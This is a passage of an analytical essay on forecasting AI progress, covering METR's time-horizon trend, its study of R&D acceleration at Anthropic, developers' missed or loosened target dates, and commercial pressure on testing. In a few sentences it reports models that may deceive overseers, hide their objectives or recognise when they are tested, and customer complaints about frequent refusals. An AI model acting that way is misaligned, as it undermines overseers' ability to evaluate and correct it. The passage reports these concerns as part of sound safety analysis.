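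One exception is *AI 2027*, which overestimated scores on a programming benchmark. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, graded it in early 2026 and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman programmer that the scenario placed in March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028.

The Metaculus date moved later for another reason. To count as "weakly general", a single system must pass a strict form of the Turing test, score well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game quickly. AI systems had mastered some of these early, but the date depends on when they master the last of the four. It also depends on whether anyone runs all the tests on one system, so forecasters must partly predict what researchers will find worth doing.

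### Reading a date from a time horizon

Many forecasters now avoid single benchmarks and use METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. A simple form of the curve is

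P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds 50 per cent of the time), and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A forecaster might extend this series to predict when models will complete some larger task, such as one that takes a working month of 167 hours.

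An increase from 12 hours to 167 is a factor of about 14, or 3.8 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. At the faster rate, the month-long horizon would arrive 11 months after Opus 4.6, in January 2027. At the slower rate, it would arrive after two years, in February 2028. These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. They come from the same measurements and differ only in how far back the trend line starts.

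The starting point matters much less than the slope. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that policymakers should watch the slope and not worry about whether the current horizon is 12 or 16 hours. At the faster rate, starting from 16 hours instead of 12 would bring the month-long horizon forward by only five weeks. But forecasters disagree most about the slope.

The forecast date also depends on the success rate required. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from spring 2026, a horizon of about 4 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. A one-month horizon is then 5.4 doublings away, which takes 16 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one. An employer who wants reliable work would care more about these dates, and might want a success rate well above 80 per cent.

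METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 167-hour target is about ten times that limit, so nobody could use those tasks to confirm that a model had reached it.

Knowing why a trend exists may help predict when it will end. *METR Time Horizons* noted that horizons had begun doubling about twice as fast as METR's original estimate of seven months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It reasoned that developers had increased spending on reinforcement learning quickly because they started from very little, and could not keep doing so once it took up a sizable part of their computing budgets. This explanation is sensible, but METR's tasks became too easy before they could show whether growth had slowed.

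### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

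Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI agents. Three of the models were very recent, having finished training between July and October. METR also interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

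METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Taking the other evidence into account as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

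The estimated speed-up depends heavily on how one analyses the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the speed-up could be greatly overstated. For example, a company whose scores appeared to rise by 8 points a year and then by 15 would seem to have nearly doubled its pace, but if the true earlier rate was 11 points, the speed-up would be only about 1.4.

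This may also explain why Epoch AI's public trend line has stayed straight while METR reports a doubling. The public line follows the best released model from any company. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with the frontier, which would not bend that line. The public record also leaves out the models Anthropic finished over the summer and autumn. Mowshowitz points out that adding internal models raised the estimate from the 1.7 Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5 to 1.9. Outsiders who watch only releases may therefore notice a change of pace some months late.

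### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent, although it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute.

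The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, and the public cannot check the reasons for it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding makes a share as high as 80 per cent less certain, though it does not directly contradict METR's, since a company can spend more on experiments and staff without speeding up the growth of its training compute.

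In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the strongest internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR's earlier trial gives another reason for doubt, since the programmers in it could not tell whether AI was helping or slowing them down.

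Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the employees may nonetheless be about right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the doubling. Progress comes partly from growth in training compute and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute contributes as much as before and the total doubles, the contribution from methods must rise from half of the old total to one and a half times it, so researchers are improving methods three times as fast.

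Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate at which they find better methods is proportional to the product of the square roots of their labour and their experimental compute, so tripling the rate without extra compute takes nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when people work faster, so Cotra estimates that the researchers would speed up perhaps tenfold.

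This is close to the employees' own figure, but the agreement isn't strong evidence. Cotra says her result is very uncertain, and slightly different assumptions could easily make it 4 or 15. The calculation is more useful for showing why a doubling surprised people. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on compute, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

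Others had expected more. Anthropic had said that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the code was as good as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with him. METR's later findings fit his conclusion but don't show that his assumption was right.

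### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version lacks key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

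Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable worry about training methods, but a weaker reason to withhold forecasts or a rough account of which bottlenecks METR considered, because rivals could hardly copy either.

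METR also has interests of its own. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, but it did criticise them. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. That report said AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two, but METR used figures from the private version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

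### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in November that forecasters have relied too heavily on benchmarks. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI agents complete tasks that the companies' staff give them. At an 80 per cent success rate, the agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

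Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap from the original *AI 2027* scenario is a factor of more than 100. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

Some of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code may need only a tenth of the time. If researchers at OpenAI and Google are such experts, the figures of 33 and 41 fall to about 3 and 4. But a factor of ten is the upper end of the estimate, and Naam is right that a sizable gap remains even then.

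If time horizons keep doubling, a gap in their level only causes a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 15 months at a doubling time of 89 days and under three years at 196 days. The growth rate therefore matters more than the gap. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply.

By October, OpenAI's agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 per cent in March. This suggests a horizon of around two hours at the lower success rate of 50 per cent, several times Naam's 16 minutes. In the simple curve with *k* equal to 1, the horizon rises in proportion to the odds of success, which went from 0.30 to 0.85. On that assumption, the horizon nearly tripled in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months.

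This calculation is rough, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents over those months. But it suggests that the agents' ability to sometimes finish hard tasks improved faster than their reliability on short ones. Naam's figure is more relevant to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. A researcher who can easily check the result and try again may get a lot of use from an agent that fails half the time.

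*AI 2027* has received three different verdicts. Its publishers found that progress in 2025 was slower than predicted, Mowshowitz reads METR's November results as several months ahead of the scenario, and Naam calls the scenario's task lengths far too high. All three can be right, because AI may speed up research a good deal by assisting people, who choose the tasks and correct the results, long before an agent can work alone for a month. METR heard a similar account at Anthropic, where AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

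### What a valid extrapolation requires

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones and concluded that the public record could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. He collected data on 62 models up to 12 August 2026 and asked five questions:

1. Has the forecaster said exactly what she is predicting, and for which systems?
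2. Do enough systems have measurements of both the predictor, such as training compute, and the outcome?
3. If a benchmark has changed, has anyone worked out how old scores relate to new ones?
4. Does the record show how testers ran each model, including its tools and computing budget?
5. Does the stated uncertainty allow for many measurements coming from one source?

Only seven of the 62 models had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. The gaps are systematic, since 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. Anyone relating compute to ability therefore has to use older models and assume that the relationship still holds for the newest.

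Changes to METR's tasks show why the third question matters. For seven models that METR measured on both the old and the new version, Costa found that one doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of seven months would then appear as 5.8 months on the new scale, although no model had improved faster. The figure is uncertain because it rests on so few models (95 per cent interval 1.02 to 1.39). METR's own estimate of the long-run doubling time changed less, from about seven months to about 6.4 months (196 days). Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 per cent distortion would take 31 models measured on both versions.

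The sources are also less varied than they appear, because METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the sample. If its tasks favour some kind of ability, all 52 share the same bias. METR documents its limitations carefully, but a forecaster who treats these results as 52 independent confirmations will be much too confident.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint with a sample chosen for a particular analysis, so its percentages do not describe the whole field. Its questions are still useful. For example, someone who says that AI will do a month's work by January 2027 has usually not said which work or how reliably, and has taken the trend from a single set of programming tasks. METR's study of Anthropic is better on some points because it compares one company's models on one index and uses several kinds of internal evidence. But outsiders cannot check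 most of that evidence, and no second group has examined it.

### Is automated research easier to schedule?

AI systems that do research could make AI progress more predictable, like other industrial work. A company can rent chips and run more agents, but it cannot hire a thousand excellent researchers in a month. If those agents find many small improvements in parallel, the surprises should partly cancel out, and a manager could estimate next year's progress from next year's computing budget. The agents would also run experiments at any hour and record every result, so the manager would have better data on how much progress a given amount of compute produces.

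Recursive self-improvement would accelerate the progress that forecasters are trying to extrapolate. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, within a year.

A small calculation shows how sensitive this conclusion is. Suppose a developer now takes six months to make the progress that used to take a year. The next year's worth may take less time because the AI researchers have improved, or more time because ideas are getting harder to find. The table shows how many years' worth of progress at the old pace the developer makes, depending on how long each year's worth takes compared with the one before.

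| Time each year's worth takes, compared with the one before | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 110% | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 70% | 2.6 | No limit after 20 months |
| 50% | No limit after 12 months | No limit |

"No limit" means that the formula no longer describes anything real, since chips, electricity or experiments that take a fixed time would hold progress back. In the first three rows, the one-year totals differ by only about a tenth, so an observer with noisy measurements could hardly tell them apart during that year. By the end of the second year, the totals differ by more than a third. To tell in advance which row applies, the observer would need to know whether the speed-up is still growing, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about that.

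METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

Automation may make research easier to plan a month ahead but harder to plan two years ahead. A developer can count its agents and measure how often they succeed, but the more of the research the agents do, the less useful the record from before 2025 is for forecasting.

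According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or level off because data or energy runs short, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems accelerate AI research. METR's estimate for October 2026 is compatible with all three possibilities.

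## Dates that developers set, and the commercial pressure behind them

Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR was not confident about the company's next 12 months. Yet developers publish dates that are years away. Leaders who doubt that anyone can schedule research may still publish a date because they need one to plan by, want to warn the public, or find that it helps them raise money. One announcement can serve all three purposes, so it is hard to judge how reliable a date is before it arrives.

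### OpenAI's intern and researcher

Altman announced OpenAI's two research targets in an October 2025 livestream. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that he said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that Pachocki said OpenAI used the dates internally to plan its work but might be "quite wrong" about them.

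Altman, too, had warned that OpenAI might fail totally. Developers can honestly plan around such doubtful dates, because a manager who has to divide chips among teams needs a working date, even if she thinks they will probably miss it.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had built its research intern. By the company's definition, an intern works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of them large enough to keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. OpenAI also took the measurements and judged the result itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the agents' success rates had generally risen since January. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents rarely did high-level planning.

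Human interns need help too, so these figures do not refute the claim, but hardly any figures could have. The definition includes no success rate, so a system that finished only one multi-day task in ten would satisfy it. It also sets no limit on how often a person may step in. OpenAI could have made the target testable by publishing in advance a set of tasks, a success rate and a limit on human help, and asking outsiders to mark the results.

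The wording of the 2028 target has changed too. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its own researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treated this as a retreat from full autonomy and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. Three months later OpenAI again wrote about an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

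These are very different targets. By September, OpenAI's agents were logging 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours its researchers worked. By a crude count of hours, AI systems were already doing a significant fraction of the research, so OpenAI should easily meet the June version on time. But building a system that can do a researcher's whole job may still require a discovery, such as a way for models to learn continually.

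### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

The wording of Anthropic's published forecast has also varied. Amodei wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, or could take much longer. In recommendations sent to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge" as soon as late 2026 or early 2027, but in a blog post about the recommendations it wrote that it expected powerful AI in that period. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that some of these statements sound like a probability above 50 per cent and others like perhaps 25.

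Anthropic defines powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on its own for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood Research infers that such a system could, with little or no human help, carry out AI research, do the remote scientific work of most companies and laboratories, and do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood would count the forecast as clearly false if AI systems obviously could not do any of these things by the start of July 2027. In late 2025 it put the forecast's chance of success at about 6 per cent.

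Redwood Research also worked backwards from March 2027 to find out what people should see along the way if Anthropic were right.

| Date | Speed of research engineers, compared with working without AI | What AI can do alone at the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most engineering tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most engineering tasks that take many months |
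| December 2026 | Far beyond people | All or nearly all research engineering |
| March 2027 | No longer relevant | Powerful AI |

Progress looks well behind the forecast in the last column. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, and people at Anthropic told METR that AI was not yet contributing much on its own to the most important parts of training.

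The speed column is harder to judge. Redwood Research estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70 per cent. METR's central guesses imply that AI has raised Anthropic's pace from about 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times, an increase of about two thirds. Probably at least one of these estimates is wrong, or AI is helping with much more than engineering. Otherwise, Anthropic's engineers would be working almost ten times as fast, when Redwood Research had expected only 1.75 times by the end of 2026.

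Even if developers had reached the June 2026 milestone on time, Redwood Research would have put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 15 per cent.

In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Amodei was right about the direction, but the change took longer than he expected, even at his own company. Redwood Research notes that the share of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster people work.

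### Releases that came late

Release dates are a more ordinary kind of promise. Altman said in February 2025 that GPT-5 would arrive in "weeks/months". OpenAI planned to release it in May, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, but released it in August.

In June 2025 Altman also postponed the release of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, from that month to later in the summer. He said OpenAI's researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed a bit longer. If so, the delay came from an unscheduled discovery that improved the model. But a company might say the same about a model that wasn't ready, and Altman gave no details.

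In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's new models would push the frontier "in the next year or so". The Indian Express reports that Meta finished pretraining a model code-named Avocado at the end of that year, and that when post-training began in January, the team set a release date of mid-March 2026. In March Meta postponed the release to at least May. Avocado had done better in internal tests than Gemini 2.5, which Google had released a year earlier, but worse than Gemini 3.0, released in November.

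Meta had a working model by the planned date, and it would have been competitive a year earlier. A spokesperson said the next model would be good and would show the company's rapid trajectory. Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under its new AI chief, Alexandr Wang, on 8 April, according to Axios. If Muse Spark was Avocado under another name, it was about three weeks late, and the reported new date was also wrong.

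| What the developer dated | Date | Outcome | What the date mostly depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | September 2026 | Declared met | What counts as an intern |
| GPT-5 | May 2025 | August 2025 | When OpenAI judged the model good enough |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | June 2025 | Postponed to later that summer | Whether to include a new result |
| Meta's Avocado | Mid-March 2026 | Postponed to at least May | How good rivals' models were |
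| OpenAI's AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due | Possibly one or more discoveries |
| Anthropic's powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open until July 2027, on Redwood Research's reading | Possibly one or more discoveries |

The four dates that have passed are weak tests of whether anyone can schedule a breakthrough. OpenAI met the intern target under a loose definition. The releases slipped by only weeks or months because each developer already had a model or knew how to make one. The last two dates will be real tests if the companies don't loosen the definitions first.

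### How money turns into a deadline

A laboratory doing pure research faces some embarrassment when it misses a target. A frontier developer faces commercial pressure as well, because it has raised money and signed contracts on the expectation that its models will keep improving.

An AI developer has to buy computing power long before it knows how much revenue that power will bring in. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at a New York Times event in December 2025 that a company that buys too little cannot serve its customers, and one that buys too much could go bankrupt. Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble* reports that he said some competitors were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks.

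Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, and that it owes this money however its business performs. That is almost 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate, or about six years at the July to September rate.

Anthropic's commitment to one supplier shows how much these contracts depend on growth. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the agreed capacity is available in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month from July to September.

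Customers mostly pay for what they use, so revenue can fall while these costs stay fixed. Anthropic acknowledges that slower growth could strain its liquidity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Customers also want new models, and more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Its quarterly growth fell from 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes much of the slowdown to a period when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

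A developer under commercial pressure needs its next model soon and needs to know roughly when it will be ready. Once sales staff have told customers when to expect the model and engineers have reserved chips to serve it, the developer has in effect set a launch date. Testers usually need a nearly finished model, so they do much of their work last.

Suppose a developer allows 100 days to build a model and 20 days to test it. If building takes 10 per cent longer than planned and the launch date holds, the testers lose half their time. With a fixed launch date, any delay in the research shortens testing, even if nobody at the company wants that. The developer could avoid this by promising testers 20 days from the day building ends and letting the launch date move.

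Fixed payments also give a developer a strong reason to keep its chips busy, because it pays for them whether or not it uses them. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models in August 2026, their share of its chips fell by about 59 per cent in a week. The allocation to other models rose by about 17 per cent, which made up for most of the drop, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's research as a whole therefore probably slowed much less than its work on its riskiest models.

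The pressure differs between companies. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could easily afford to launch a model a month late. It would risk losing customers to a rival by waiting, whereas a company with less cash might have trouble paying its suppliers.

Commercial pressure does not always work against safety. Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can understand and control, so building safe models brings commercial success, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, but less so for a model that deceives its overseers without causing customers any trouble. Customers also dislike some safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers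 ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic began to ease some restrictions on the Mythos and Fable models after customers complained about how often they refused requests. This was an improvement if the refusals were mostly mistakes, but pressure to sell makes it hard for a company to judge that well.

### Have developers cut their tests short?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

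Both accounts could be true. A computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, so a shorter test is not always a worse one. But people who look for new kinds of misbehaviour have to study a model's answers, form a suspicion and try new prompts based on it, and automation shortens this work much less. More capable models also need longer tests, because a tester can learn little in a few days about how an agent behaves over a week-long task.

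A case at Anthropic is a counterexample. In early 2025 its safety team raised concerns, only days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei told staff to take the time they needed, and the model turned out to be less dangerous than they had feared, according to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, which relays an account from Bloomberg. The story reflects well on Amodei, but it also shows that important results can arrive very close to a launch, and that the testers' time depended on his decision. In September 2026 OpenAI went further and dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

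More recently, Anthropic has warned in its prospectus, the document that a company must publish before selling shares, that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. The company also warns that models may recognise when they are being tested, and that some abilities may become apparent only after release. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense.

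These warnings show that Anthropic considers the danger real enough to mention to investors, but not that it has shortened any tests. Lawyers include even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits.

According to Financial Express, Hassabis told Abram that developers cannot fully understand a system until millions of people have tried it. That is a good argument for releasing a model whose likely faults are minor, but not for releasing one that might help someone build a weapon, because the first user to find the fault could do serious harm.

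There is too little public evidence to show whether developers in general test less than they used to. To find out, someone would need to know when testers received each model, how many hours they spent testing it, and whether a bad result changed the launch date. Embedded evaluators could record all of this without revealing how the developer trained the model.

### Does commerce speed up research or hold it back?

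Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019 and worked on the research that became o1, its first reasoning model. He left because he wanted to do risky fundamental research, which he no longer thought possible there. He argues that the big laboratories are all refining the same transformer technology because they must constantly show strong results to keep users and justify the cost of their chips. Rigid departments also make it hard to work across teams, and highly paid researchers avoid projects that might lose them their jobs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*.

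Someone who has just resigned is likely to dwell on what went wrong. Tworek's own career is also a partial counterexample, because OpenAI developed reasoning models while it was selling ChatGPT. But managers with a launch date to meet would probably behave as he describes, since many small improvements are less risky for them than one large idea. Commercial pressure may therefore be one reason progress looks so regular from outside, and it could lead to fewer discoveries of the kind that Sutskever thinks the field still needs.

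Hassabis told Abram that he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer, where the best scientists could have worked together and understood each step before taking the next. Meanwhile, companies would have used narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, to develop medicines and materials. He thought general AI might have taken a decade or two longer this way, so by his estimate commercial competition has brought it much closer.

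Demis Hassabis also thinks commercial pressure slows research in some ways. He told Albergotti in January 2026 that developers now have to divide their computing power between serving customers and training new models, and that commercial pressure stops them from sharing some research (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Albergotti concludes that the success of today's AI could delay whatever comes after it. People at other laboratories told him that secrecy makes little difference because researchers change jobs so often that the ideas spread anyway.

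Sutskever tried to escape this problem in 2024 by founding Safe Superintelligence, a company with a single goal and no products to sell before reaching it. He and his co-founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). The company therefore has no launch dates that could cut its testing short, but it depends on investors' money until it succeeds, and they won't wait indefinitely.

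The case for commerce is that frontier research is now too expensive to do without commercial funding. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and took in $4.6 billion in revenue, so investors covered the rest. Mowshowitz reports that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Without customers, Anthropic could not have paid for so many experiments, including safety experiments on its strongest models. It has long argued that it needs such models to lead on safety, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023.

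*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figure, safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. That week may not be typical, and some safety work needs people more than chips. Even so, most of the research that customers pay for evidently goes into making models more capable.

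### What Anthropic told its investors

In the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. It says the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that it must divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. According to Wang and Soni, it also calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". An investor could reasonably conclude that the company's caution depends on keeping up regular releases.

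Anthropic also expects its safety problem to get harder. Its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The company's ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" because models are getting better at hiding their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also finds that its business plan depends on recursive self-improvement and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks after the filing became public, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no one else had agreed to slow down. This was a small step, but more than Mowshowitz had expected.

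Shareholders would find it hard to stop such a delay. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance their interests against the responsible development of AI. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares for this reason. The founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. The company has also warned investors in writing that safety could slow it down, which gives it a good defence if one of them sues. It can therefore sell shares to the public and still choose to wait. If it hurries, competition and costs are likelier reasons than pressure from shareholders.

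### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. The rise suggests that investors do not punish every delay.

But a share price moves for many reasons. Financial economists try to isolate the effect of an announcement by subtracting the return they would have expected without it:

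Abnormal return = *r* − (*a* + *b* × *m*)

Here *r* is the share's return that day and *m* is the return of the whole market. They estimate *a* and *b* from months of earlier trading, and check whether the abnormal return is large compared with the share's usual unexplained movements. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, far too few to estimate *a*, *b* or the size of those usual movements. A 15.9 per cent rise would be extraordinary for an established company, but the prices of newly listed shares often swing widely.

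Even a reliable abnormal return would not show what investors thought of the delay. Amodei announced it in an essay that also proposed new laws for frontier developers, and OpenAI published its own proposals the same day. Investors may have hoped that regulation would hold back Anthropic's rivals. They may also have been relieved that the delay wasn't longer, or taken it as a sign that the current models were selling well.

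The rise in the share price is weak evidence against the idea that markets make any delay impossible, since investors would hardly have bid the shares up if they thought a six-week delay would ruin the company. A better test will come later in 2027, when the postponed model would otherwise have been on sale. If customers still prefer models less than six months old, Anthropic will find out what the delay cost.

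## Safety commitments that depend on research

Postponing a model gives safety researchers more time, but nobody can promise what they will find. Popper's argument applies to safety research as well as capabilities research, because anyone who could describe exactly how to catch a model deceiving its overseers would already have the method. A developer therefore cannot promise either kind of breakthrough by a certain date.

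A developer can delay its own next capability by not working on it, but it cannot develop a missing safeguard sooner just by deciding to.

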